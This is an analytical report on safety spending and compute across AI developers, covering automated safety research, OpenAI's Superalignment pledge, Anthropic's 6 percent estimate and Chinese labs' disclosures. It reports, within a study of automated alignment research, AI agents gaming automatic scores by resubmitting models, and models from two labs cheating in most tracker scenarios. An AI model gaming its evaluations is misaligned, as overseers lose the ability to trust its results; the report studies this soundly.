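Some research on safety methods needs only small models. Chen and colleagues did most of their work on models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, and found that the best methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. They also ran two searches on bigger open-weight models, one with 32 billion parameters and the other with 72 billion. Each search used 12 AI agents for a week. At the roughly $4 an hour they report for an agent's inference, the agents would have cost about $8,000 per search, excluding the chips for training and testing.

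Safety research takes more computing power when a problem appears only in strong models. Each experiment on a strong model needs more chips, and Chen and colleagues expect some failures to appear only when an agent works for days. A researcher who can test hundreds of ideas in half-hour runs may manage only a few when each run takes a week. Researchers also need access to a model's internal numbers to build a probe, so they cannot build one if they can use the model only through its developer's service. Developers have this access to their own models, but a small developer's model may be too weak to show the problem the developer wants to study.

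### Fixed costs and the size of the budget

Human red-teaming, trials with novices and the first version of a filter are close to fixed costs. The cost of automated tests is partly fixed, because the number of tokens stays the same but each token costs less on a smaller model. Monitoring costs grow with traffic. Developers decide how much to spend on safety research, although experiments on a strong model have a minimum cost.

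If F is the fixed cost, B the developer's budget, and v the part of safety spending that grows with the budget, expressed as a share of it, then:

safety share = v + F/B

Suppose, for illustration, that safety work costs a developer a fixed $25 million plus 1 percent of its budget. A developer with a $10 billion budget would spend $125 million on safety, or 1.25 percent of its budget, while one with a $500 million budget would spend $30 million, or 6 percent. The fixed cost is larger than the proportional cost for any budget below $2.5 billion.

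The result depends heavily on F. With fixed costs of $5 million, the smaller developer's share would fall to 2 percent. The result also depends on whether B is the whole budget or only compute. If $24 million of the original $25 million pays for people, the remaining $1 million adds only 0.2 percentage points to safety's share of a $500 million compute budget. The published prices of automated tests suggest that most of the fixed cost is people, so a small developer's disadvantage would be much larger in its total budget than in its compute budget.

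### Alexander's estimate

The $25 million in this example matches an estimate by the blogger Scott Alexander in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He considers laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. As he describes them, they would require the biggest companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models can hack critical infrastructure or help make biological weapons. He estimated the annual budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that do similar tests, at $5 million and $15 million, then raised the total to $25 million because companies pay higher salaries.

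He compared this with the $25 billion to $75 billion that he expected GPT-6 to cost to train. The tests would add 0.1 percent to the training cost at the low end of that range and about 0.03 percent at the high end. People who work at AI labs told him that most of the cost of testing would come from complexity, personnel and delay. They suggested a figure of 1 percent of training costs, ten times his 0.1 percent.

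Alexander's training cost looks high, since OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on all its compute in 2025. But $25 million is still only 0.15 percent of that amount. For the largest labs, his conclusion that testing is cheap holds even if the training cost is far off.

The same spending on tests would take up a larger share of a small developer's budget. Spending $25 million would add 18 percent to MiniMax's $141 million research compute budget, and 78 percent to the roughly $32 million of it that went to final training runs. The informants' 1 percent figure is even harder to apply to a small developer, because it could mean a share of spending or a fixed amount of work. As a share, it would be about $1.4 million of MiniMax's research compute budget. As a fixed amount of work, based on a $25 billion training run, it would cost $250 million, more than MiniMax's entire compute budget.

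A small developer probably needs less than $25 million. METR and Apollo test models from several companies and also do research, and a developer can run public tests with a small staff. Salaries are lower at Chinese labs, and the laws Alexander describes are aimed mainly at the biggest companies. But a small team may find it harder to spare the people who know the model well, who are needed to find out why it failed a test.

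### AI agents as safety researchers

If staff are the main expense, a developer could try to replace some of their work with computing power. In an August 2026 study, Chen and colleagues tested this on ten common faults, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training).

For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a method and wrote it up before seeing any results. Another model then checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on test questions or copying answers from a stronger model. If the code passed, the agent trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one Nvidia H200 chip, and a separate program scored it. The agents shared their results and tried again.

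The best methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the best method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The researchers compared the agents with 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the faults, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

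The comparison favours the agents because the people could not test and improve their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues treat the comparison as evidence for dividing the work, with people building the tests and refining the methods that agents find.

The costs are low. Five agents working for 48 hours at $4 an hour each cost $960 per fault, or $9,600 for all ten, excluding chips for training and testing. Anthropic's earlier experiment with automated researchers, described above, cost $22 per agent-hour, including model training. At that rate, the ten searches would have cost at most about $53,000. A human researcher earned up to $1,200 for a single idea.

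The low cost depends on having a good automatic score. In 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4 percent, the agents cheated, most often by resubmitting the same model to try for a better score by chance. None of these attempts was among the reported methods. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, worry more about tasks where even experts find it hard to judge an answer. Agents could then produce convincing research with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice, and a developer might release a dangerous model because it believed the research. The August study avoids this difficulty by choosing faults that already have benchmarks, so it is weak evidence about problems that nobody yet knows how to measure.

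A small developer could benefit quickly when working on known problems. Anthropic has published the software that runs the agents, and even a non-profit can afford a few thousand dollars. But the developer also needs access to an agent as capable as Claude Opus 4.8 and people who can build reliable tests. Chen and colleagues inspected about 25 examples and 25 model answers by hand for every benchmark they considered.

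Large labs can run many more agents, but the extra searching may not help much. For deception, Chen and colleagues audited methods on a scale where lower scores are safer. A method near the bottom of the ranking scored 8.1, one near the middle scored 5.4 and the top-ranked method scored 5.7. They tested only two faults this way and do not know whether the gains stop. If the gains do stop, a developer that can afford only part of the search would lose little on faults of this kind.

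## What leading US labs have disclosed about safety's share

In July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a research team that would look for ways to control AI systems smarter than any person. Co-founder and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever led it with researcher Jan Leike. OpenAI promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years." Less than a year later, both leaders had left and OpenAI had disbanded the team. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) reported for Fortune that OpenAI had never kept the promise.

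### What the 20 percent meant

The 20 percent was a share of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so it did not grow when OpenAI bought more, although many people read it as a fifth of all the compute the company would ever have. "Secured" is vague, since it could mean only chips already running or also include chips reserved for later.

OpenAI left the timetable open too. A person familiar with the team's work told Kahn that the team never learned whether to expect 20 percent each year for four years, 5 percent a year, or perhaps 1 or 2 percent for three years and most of the total in the fourth. These readings give very different amounts of compute. The table below counts OpenAI's compute in July 2023 as 100 units, and its last column assumes that OpenAI's total has tripled every year since. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by You, gives that growth rate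 for OpenAI's compute spending.

| Reading of the pledge | Units a year, first three years | Units in the fourth year | Share of OpenAI's total in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent each year | 20 | 20 | 0.7% |
| 5 percent each year | 5 | 5 | 0.2% |
| 1 to 2 percent, then the rest | 1 to 2 | 14 to 17 | 0.5 to 0.6% |

Spending is only a rough guide to computing power because newer chips do more work per dollar, but any error this causes would make the true percentages even lower. The fourth year runs until July 2027, and on any of these readings OpenAI could meet that year's part of the pledge with less than 1 percent of its compute.

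OpenAI also left unclear which teams would get the compute. In its announcement, it dedicated the 20 percent to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment". It called the Superalignment team its main research bet but said it expected many teams to contribute. The team could therefore have received less than the full 20 percent without OpenAI breaking its pledge.

### What the Superalignment team received

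About six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had in July 2023. OpenAI reviewed its compute budgets every quarter, and the team's budget was far smaller than the pledge suggested. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute between reviews, but OpenAI's leaders routinely turned down the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, passed on the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions.

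The team still published some research, including experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one. One of Kahn's sources said the shortage of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas. When Leike resigned in May 2024, he also wrote publicly that "sometimes we were struggling for compute".

Kahn's sources disagreed about when the team's compute shortage began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive and OpenAI's staff forced Altman's return. Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the one person with enough influence to argue for its compute. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the start. OpenAI had far more compute than most developers, so the shortage resulted mainly from the priorities of OpenAI's leaders.

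Kahn's sources stayed anonymous, some because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. But their accounts agree on the main point, and Leike's public statement supports them. The accounts are good evidence of the compute one team of about 25 people received, but much weaker evidence about OpenAI's safety work as a whole, because people close to one team may not know what the others received.

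In April 2026, the New Yorker reported more specifically that the team got only about 1 to 2 percent of OpenAI's compute, on the company's oldest hardware, according to a summary by the newsletter Tech Brew. If that is a percentage of chips, the team's share of computation was even lower, because older chips are slower.

The summary does not specify whether the total was OpenAI's compute in July 2023 or its growing compute while the team existed. If OpenAI's compute tripled every year, it would have grown about 2.5-fold in the ten months before OpenAI disbanded the team, and 1 to 2 percent of the total would then have equalled 2.5 to 5 percent of the July 2023 amount. That is well short of 20 percent a year, but the top of the range would meet the pledge if it meant 5 percent a year. Even 1 to 2 percent of the July 2023 amount would be consistent with a plan to deliver most of the compute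 in the fourth year. The reports show that OpenAI gave the team much less than most people expected, but they cannot show that it broke the literal terms of the pledge.

### OpenAI's reply

Later in 2024, US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour its commitment. OpenAI answered that it had committed at least 20 percent of the compute it had secured to AI safety "over a multi-year period" and was still upholding this. It added that the commitment was "always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company", not to a specific team. Altman made the same point in public.

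This is partly consistent with the 2023 announcement, in which OpenAI expected several teams to contribute. But by 2024 the purpose of the compute had broadened from aligning superintelligence, which did not yet exist, to AI safety in general. That could include teaching ChatGPT to refuse dangerous requests or testing a product before launch, and OpenAI would have to do much of that work even without a pledge.

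The company's priorities had moved the same way. When Leike resigned, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described an approach that emphasized testing models under development over theoretical work about future ones. Altman later told the New Yorker that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects", according to Tech Brew. OpenAI may already have used the promised amount of computing power several times over if safety-adjacent projects count, but very little of it if only research on superintelligence does. It does not appear to have published a figure under either definition.

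### Anthropic's measurement

In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6 percent of its compute for AI research and development between July 13 and 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. The estimate covers only one week, but it is much easier to interpret than OpenAI's pledge because Anthropic specified the dates and the total from which it calculated the share.

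Anthropic calls the result conservative because it counted work as capability research when it advanced safety and capability equally. If such work used 10 percent of research compute, for example, counting half of it as safety would raise safety's share from 6 to 11 percent. Other choices could make the estimate too high. Evaluations of a model's hacking skill count as safety work, but they also help a developer track the model's progress.

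A single week may not be typical either. Suppose safety takes 6 percent of research compute in most weeks but 16 percent in the four weeks before a release, when testing is heaviest. With three releases a year, the annual average would be 8.3 percent. A sample from an ordinary week would understate that average by more than a quarter, and a sample from a busy week would nearly double it. These swings may be smaller at Anthropic than at a developer with one big release a year. Anthropic's draft prospectus describes a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, so the company is probably often testing one model while training another.

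The share can also rise without any extra safety work. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports that Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns. If a company uses 6 units of research compute for safety and 94 for capability, safety's share is 6 percent. If it then postpones a training run that needs 30 units and gives the chips to customers, the share rises to 8.6 percent, although the safety teams still have 6 units. Anyone tracking the share over time would need to note such delays.

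Anthropic plans to publish its measurements regularly, which would eventually show a trend. It expects the numbers to change if leading labs agree to slow down together. It also plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access to internal systems and data comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have. Anthropic says these evaluators will monitor measures such as its compute allocation.

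Anthropic calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process", as quoted by Wheatley (2026) in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*. That is true of the number of chips running and the hours they run, but an outside evaluator would find it harder to tell safety research from capability research. Anthropic acknowledges that labs have no standard methods for these measurements, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

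### The 12 percent figure

Press accounts of Anthropic's estimate also give a figure of 12 percent but disagree about what it measures. Soni, Business Today and The Indian Express describe it as safety's share of the compute for AI-driven research, which AI agents carry out with limited human direction. EconoTimes describes it as the share of all research and development compute that went to AI-driven research, whether or not that research was about safety.

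If most of the press is right, safety took 12 percent of the compute the agents used, compared with 6 percent of the compute for all of Anthropic's research. Safety would then have had a larger share of the agents' work than of the rest of the research, and the agents could have used at most about half of the total compute. If EconoTimes is right, AI-driven research used about twice as much compute as safety, and the 12 percent figure doesn't show how much of that research concerned safety.

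More outlets support the first interpretation, though journalists often follow one another. Soni also reports that Anthropic called both figures conservative because of how it classified mixed work, an explanation that makes sense only if both are safety shares. But EconoTimes' version is also plausible. It mentions that Anthropic discussed two possible policies, reserving compute for safety and limiting the share available to AI agents. Measuring the agents' share would be a natural first step toward such a limit. In either case, safety's share of all Anthropic's research and development compute is 6 percent, not 12.

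### Safety in Anthropic's prospectus

In a draft prospectus that Reuters saw in September 2026, Anthropic did not disclose how much it spends on safety research and said that the returns on its safety investments were unclear, according to The Indian Express. It also told investors that safety research competes with model development for limited compute, money and skilled researchers. Anthropic filed the prospectus publicly on October 26, 2026.

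Tom's Hardware gives a detailed breakdown of compute costs in the public version, with no category for safety. Anthropic reports its total spending and the cost of serving customers. Tom's Hardware estimated the other two amounts below.

| Compute and infrastructure | January to June 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
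| Free access to Claude, at most | $119 million | $640 million |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |

Safety work is probably spread over several of these lines. Safety research, training and testing fall under training and research. The filters that check paying customers' requests presumably fall under the cost of serving those customers. The blanks that Tom's Hardware lists in the public filing concern revenue and purchase commitments, so filling them in would not reveal what Anthropic spends on safety.

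In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi thinks that Anthropic plays down its willingness to accept real costs for safety because it wants to sound like a normal company. If so, the lack of a safety figure does not necessarily mean that spending is low, since investors might well prefer lower safety spending.

Chips, not money, limit Anthropic's safety work. The company had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June 2026, as thezvi notes. When it runs short of chips, it can rent compute briefly, but usually at a higher price per unit.

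### The 6 percent in dollars

If safety took 6 percent of the $5.93 billion for training, research and internal use, Anthropic's compute for safety cost about $360 million in the first half of 2026. This is an illustrative estimate, not a figure from the company's accounts. The measured week came after the period ended, and internal use may include office work that Anthropic would not count as research and development. The estimate also holds only if safety teams use the same mix of chips as everyone else. If they get older, cheaper chips, as the Superalignment team reportedly did, their share of the cost would be lower than their share of chip-hours.

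The amount would be larger for the quarter that includes the measured week. You reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure from July to September, more than in the first half of the year. If 66 percent again went to training, research and internal use, safety's 6 percent of that share would be about $400 million for the quarter, or $30 million a week.

At the rates in their listing documents, MiniMax would have spent about $240 million on all its compute in 2025 and Z.ai (Zhipu) about $384 million. Anthropic's $360 million for safety in half a year is one and a half times the full-year estimate for MiniMax and slightly less than the one for Z.ai.

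The periods are a year apart, and Anthropic grew enormously in between. Applying the 6 percent to the roughly $4.1 billion that Anthropic spent on research compute in 2025 gives about $250 million, which is close to MiniMax's entire compute spending that year and about two-thirds of Z.ai's. But Anthropic has not published a safety share for 2025, and it may have been quite different.

The companies also define their spending differently. Anthropic's total for 2026 includes infrastructure as well as compute, while the Chinese totals come from listing documents that use their own categories. None of this is likely to change the overall comparison. If safety's true share at Anthropic were 4 percent instead of 6, its safety spending for the first half of 2026 would still be about $240 million, as much as MiniMax's estimated compute spending for all of 2025.

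Anthropic's own budget grew about fivefold in a year. In the first half of 2025, $360 million would have been 30 percent of what the company spent on training, research and internal use. Over the following year, Anthropic could have cut safety's share from 30 to 6 percent without reducing the amount, or kept the share at 6 percent and increased the amount fivefold. The published figures do not show which is closer to what happened.

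Using the compute for safety also means forgoing revenue, a cost that does not appear in the accounts. Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 from compute that cost $2.38 billion to run for paying customers, or almost $7 of revenue per dollar spent on that compute. At that average rate, the compute used for safety could have brought in about $2.5 billion. The loss was probably smaller, because the customers still waiting may not have paid as much as existing ones, and Anthropic could have cut other research to serve them. Still, Anthropic's leaders have a strong commercial reason to keep safety's share low, even with more than $130 billion in the bank.

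The $360 million excludes most of Anthropic's spending on staff. Compute and infrastructure accounted for $7.33 billion of the company's $12.65 billion in operating expenses in 2025, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*. The rest included salaries, so safety's share of the whole budget could be higher or lower than 6 percent.

### The other leading labs

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do not appear to have published a safety share for 2026 comparable to Anthropic's 6 percent, which is a share of research and development. OpenAI's figures, up to 16 percent for safety reasoning and about 20 percent for monitoring, are for safeguards.

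Compute for safety research and compute for safety monitoring are easy to confuse. Ghaffary wrote in the Bloomberg article *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that between 6 and 12 percent of Anthropic's computing resources went toward "safety monitoring". That figure and OpenAI's 20 percent measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show that OpenAI does more for safety. Suppose a lab splits 100 units of compute evenly between research and customers. If it gives 6 percent of its research compute to safety and adds monitoring equal to 20 percent of the inference it covers, it uses 3 units for safety research and about 8 for monitoring, so both percentages could describe the same lab.

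For some labs, it would be hard even to decide what to count as total compute. Google's chips also serve its other businesses, so safety's share of "all compute" could be tiny even if DeepMind gave safety a generous share of its research compute. xAI rents out much of its capacity. Its agreement with Anthropic is worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, which Tom's Hardware expects in December 2026. If xAI counted those chips in its total, its safety share would look smaller, and any safety work Anthropic did on them would have to count as Anthropic's. Measuring safety's share of research and development compute, as Anthropic did, avoids both problems.

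## What can be inferred about developers that publish no figures

DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral do not appear to have published any safety share, so they cannot be compared with Anthropic's 6 percent. Outsiders have to judge them mainly by their research papers, test reports and job postings. None of these takes much computing power to produce, so they are better evidence of a company's priorities than of its computing resources.

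### Published papers

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) estimates how much of three labs' published research is about safety. It covers 59 posts on OpenAI's blog from 2016 to 2025, 86 on Anthropic's from 2021 to 2025, and 233 papers in Google DeepMind's index, which starts in 2023. A language model estimated from each title the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. Titles with a safety probability above one half counted as safety research, and a regression then estimated how each lab's safety share had changed over time.

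The study plots the shares as curves and gives no percentages for any lab. OpenAI's share rose, DeepMind's rose slightly and Anthropic's fell markedly. The samples are small. OpenAI published about six posts a year, so one more or one fewer safety post changes a year's share by about 17 percentage points.

Anthropic's fall may not be real. Readers of the study pointed out that it left out Anthropic's separate alignment website, where the company puts many of its safety results. DeepMind's share may be too low because it publishes a lot of scientific work that has nothing to do with chatbots.

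Readers also raised a more basic objection, that labs rarely publish research that makes their best models more capable. Suppose a lab runs 100 projects, 10 of them on safety. If it publishes 8 of the safety projects and 8 of the other 90, half its papers are about safety. If it publishes 80 percent of both kinds, only 10 percent are. The lab puts the same effort into safety in both cases, but it looks five times as committed when it withholds most of its other research.

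This bias would count against many Chinese developers, which are often more open about their methods. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, a 2025 podcast interview, the host says that Chinese companies publish all sorts of methods at international conferences. A count of DeepSeek's papers would include MLA and GRPO as capability research, but would miss similar methods that a US lab kept secret.

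The study covers no developer with less compute, because none keeps a comparably well-organized list of its research. It says people who work on AI safety commonly believe that Anthropic devotes the most resources to safety and Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba the least, but it could not test the lower end of that ranking.

Brian Tse runs Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety and governance. He said on a podcast that Concordia had found around 31 groups in China that had published a few papers on AI safety. This is evidence of a Chinese research field, but it does not show what any one developer spends on safety. Concordia advises Chinese labs on their safety frameworks and takes part in national standards committees, which gives it good access but makes it less independent as a reviewer.

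### Test reports

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares what nine developers have published about the dangers of a recent model. The institute is a US non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The table summarises its findings on two dangers, and the page counts come from the index's page references.

| Developer and model | Biological and chemical weapons | Hacking | Pages on both |
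|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Muse Spark | Scientific knowledge, laboratory problems, agent tasks | Knowledge, agent tasks, refusals, insecure code | 35 |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Red-teaming by 11 experts, four other kinds of test | Three kinds of test, plus one by the UK's AI Security Institute | 16 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Seven kinds of internal test, outside tests, bug bounty | Four kinds of internal test, three outside testers | 14 |
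| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Question sets, expert red-teaming, outside tests | Two sets of challenges, outside tests | 7 |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Question sets | Two benchmarks | 2 |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | No details | One benchmark score | None on risk |
| DeepSeek, V4 | Nothing | Nothing | 0 |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3.5 Max | Nothing | Nothing | 0 |
| Mistral, Mistral Large 3 | Nothing | Nothing | 0 |

Page count is a crude measure of testing, so Meta did not necessarily test twice as much as Anthropic. But the difference between several pages and none is hard to dismiss. The index does not cover Moonshot or MiniMax, so Z.ai is the only small developer in this comparison with public accounts.

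Z.ai's one result suggests that a lack of computing power was not the main obstacle to assessing risk. Its technical report gives GLM-5 a score of 43.2 percent on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find vulnerabilities in real software. Anthropic used the same benchmark to assess the risk from Claude, but Z.ai presented its score only as a sign of skill. Z.ai had already run the test, but a risk assessment also required someone to work out what an attacker could do with a model that good.

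A developer may also test its models and publish nothing. The Future of Life Institute says it often cannot tell poor transparency from poor practice and has to take companies' own claims on trust. In the institute's survey, Z.ai reported that it had practised withdrawing a model worldwide and had held an emergency drill within the past year. It also said it had an internal plan for keeping human-level AI under control but had not published it because the field was changing too quickly. If these answers are true, a reader of Z.ai's public documents would underestimate its safety work.

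US labs have legal reasons to publish more. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new model. Some of the 35 pages on Muse Spark may therefore reflect the law more than Meta's commitment to testing. A small developer that the law doesn't cover could run similar tests without having to report them.

### Safety staff

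People account for much of the cost of safety work, so staff numbers would usefully supplement the share of compute spent on it. The Future of Life Institute asked companies how many technical employees worked mainly on safety. Z.ai answered "10+", all in a centre that handles immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks and building classifiers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named their teams but gave no numbers. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not return the survey.

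Ten people is a small team, since OpenAI's Superalignment team alone had about 25. Ten people paid at DeepSeek's rate for junior researchers would cost $1 million to $2 million a year, less than 1 percent of Z.ai's estimated compute spending for 2025. But "10+" is a minimum, and Z.ai may have other employees who spend part of their time on safety.

Job postings are another place to look for signs of safety staff. Wu, Denain and Ho (2026), in *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, studied openings at DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba. Their table of what the companies are hiring for lists eight areas, including coding, robotics, voice and companion chatbots, but not safety.

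The companies may still have had safety job openings. Wu and colleagues were studying chips, products and commercial strategy, and they do not report searching for safety jobs. Their eight areas are mostly kinds of product, so a job training models to refuse dangerous requests would not fit any of them.

Even a proper search of job postings would have limits. Postings show only vacancies, so a company with a full safety team would have no safety postings. DeepSeek had only 47 postings, so a single safety job would have made up 2 percent of them. Nearly a fifth of the open engineering roles at the Chinese companies were for students and recent graduates, whom a company may assign to a team only after hiring them.

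Large companies may also employ safety staff outside the AI lab. According to the index, Alibaba divides the work between its Qwen team and a security team that serves the wider company. Someone who looked only at Qwen's job postings would miss the security team. In Chinese, the word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a search for it would also find jobs in ordinary computer security and censorship.

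### Content security in China

Chinese developers must do safety work that Western comparisons may undercount. To launch a model legally in China, a company must first file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and meet the regulator's standards, according to China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and politics. A standard that took effect in November 2025 lists 31 risks. Developers must filter their training data and keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, updated at least once a month. The questions must cover every language the service supports and every kind of content it generates.

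Some of the 31 risks would also appear on a Western list, but political ones come first, such as "undermining national unity and social stability". One of the bodies behind the standard helped write a set of sample questions that treats support for democracy in Taiwan as an example.

The standard is formally voluntary, but the Future of Life Institute explains that regulators use it to judge whether companies comply with binding rules. Penalties under those rules include suspension of the service and fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5 percent of turnover. No binding national rule explicitly covers the dangers that Western system cards focus on, such as help with biological weapons. A Chinese developer with little money to spare therefore has a much stronger legal reason to test for political content than for dangerous scientific knowledge.

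Content security probably takes little computing power. Answering 2,000 questions with 1,000 tokens each would cost about $20 at $10 per million tokens. Filtering the training data costs more. Checking 10 trillion tokens with a 4-billion-parameter classifier, which needs about 8 billion operations per token, would take about 90,000 hours on H100 chips at 25 percent utilisation. At $2 an hour, that would cost about $180,000, or 0.1 percent of what MiniMax spent on compute in nine months. Most of the expense is probably staff time for writing questions, checking answers and dealing with the regulator.

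The rules seem to affect how developers train their models. China Media Project asked models from Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Z.ai's and DeepSeek's models recommended none and praised the government's efforts instead. Alibaba's model named some programmes but added similar praise. The researchers reached DeepSeek's model through another company's service, which suggests that the behaviour came from the model's training rather than a filter on DeepSeek's website.

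If a company used 3 percent of its research compute for restricting political content and 1 percent for addressing other dangers, it could report a safety share of 4 percent in China, while a Western reviewer might count only 1 percent. Actual compute use would be harder to divide, because the same refusal training and filters can block both a question about explosives and one about Taiwan.

This difference also affects how to read a pledge that 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024. The companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Z.ai, promised to test their models for safety. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, took it as a sign that Chinese and Western developers largely agree on the need for safeguards against catastrophic risks. China Media Project is more sceptical, partly because ten signatories had contributed to the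 content standard.

Their involvement shows that the companies knew the official meaning of "safety", but they could also have had catastrophic risks in mind. Whichever meaning they intended, the pledge is weak evidence about resources, since a company can sign it without committing any particular amount of money or computing power. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers dismissed such commitments as "generic and used only as a reference".

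### Whether compute explains the differences

If a shortage of compute were the main reason for weak safety work, developers with plenty of it should consistently do better safety work. The Future of Life Institute's grades allow a rough check. Seven experts graded the nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence up to June 3, 2026. Each company's overall score is the average of its six grades, on a scale from 0 to 4.3.

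| Developer | H100-equivalents | Overall score | Risk assessment | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 2.28 | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 2.01 | C+ | C |
| Meta | 1 million | 1.32 | D+ | D- |
| Z.ai | 15,000 to 29,000 | 0.88 | F | C- |
| Alibaba | Unknown | 0.87 | F | C- |
| xAI | 615,000 | 0.65 | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | About 20,000 | 0.47 | F | D- |
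| Mistral | Unknown | 0.33 | F | F |

The chip figures for the US labs are Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025. The figure for Z.ai is the number of chips it could have rented with its spending in the first half of 2025, and the figure for DeepSeek comes from the leaked recording of May 2026.

The five leading US labs average 1.78 and the other four 0.64, so developers with more compute score better as a group. But xAI scored lower than Z.ai, despite having roughly 20 to 40 times as many chips. Within the leading group, Anthropic has about twice as many chips as xAI and scored 2.01 points higher, a larger gap than the 1.14 points between the two groups' averages.

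Scores have also changed too quickly for compute to be the main explanation. The previous edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) put Meta and xAI in the same lower tier as the Chinese companies. Fortune (2025) gives the order below the top three as xAI, Z.ai, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, all with a D or D-. Seven months later Meta had risen to fourth place and xAI had fallen to seventh. Meta had published a fuller safety framework and its long report on Muse Spark, and the reviewers noticed a change in its attitude to risk after a leadership reshuffle. xAI had stopped answering the institute's survey, though it had answered for every earlier edition.

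xAI is the clearest case of low priority. The reviewers found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team, and they criticised it for publishing no tests of whether its model could automate AI research. Yet it had enough computing power to rent an entire data centre to Anthropic. Tests on the models themselves also suggest that plenty of compute is no guarantee of good behaviour, since one model each from xAI and Google cheated in more than half of the scenarios reported in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

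The index is not well suited to detecting a shortage of compute, however. Three of its six areas, which make up half the overall score, cover safety frameworks, governance and information sharing. A company can do well in them by adopting policies, publishing documents and answering questions. A whistleblower protection policy, for example, requires no compute. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, which measures agreement with a political position.

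Mistral, which ranked last, told AFP that the framework does not suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. This objection is fair for some indicators. For example, the index assesses whether a company stops users from removing a model's safeguards by further training, which a developer can hardly do if it lets anyone download its models. But releasing open models does not prevent a company from publishing a safety framework or returning the survey. China's content rules cannot explain Mistral's low score either.

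Developers with more compute did not get better grades for current harms either. These grades cover both safety benchmarks and real incidents. Z.ai and Alibaba scored higher than Meta and xAI. A $375 million jury verdict over children's safety lowered Meta's grade, and reports that people used Grok to make sexual images of minors lowered xAI's. A company with hundreds of millions of users has more opportunities for such incidents, so this comparison probably makes the smaller developers look better than they should.

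Compute should matter most in risk assessment, where all five leading US labs scored higher than the other four developers. But the gap between xAI's D- and the F given to the other four is small, and any of them could afford to close it, because xAI earned its grade with a handful of question sets and benchmarks. Those four must therefore have decided either not to run the tests or not to publish the results.

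Compute may help explain the difference between a D and a C+. The three leaders gave their models tools and many attempts at long tasks, tested versions without refusal training and worked with outside evaluators. This takes more chips and more skilled staff, but money does not guarantee thorough testing, even among the leaders. According to the reviewers, none of the nine companies had run a controlled trial of how much its flagship model helps people cause harm, though the richest could easily have paid for one.

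## How scarce computing power affects release decisions

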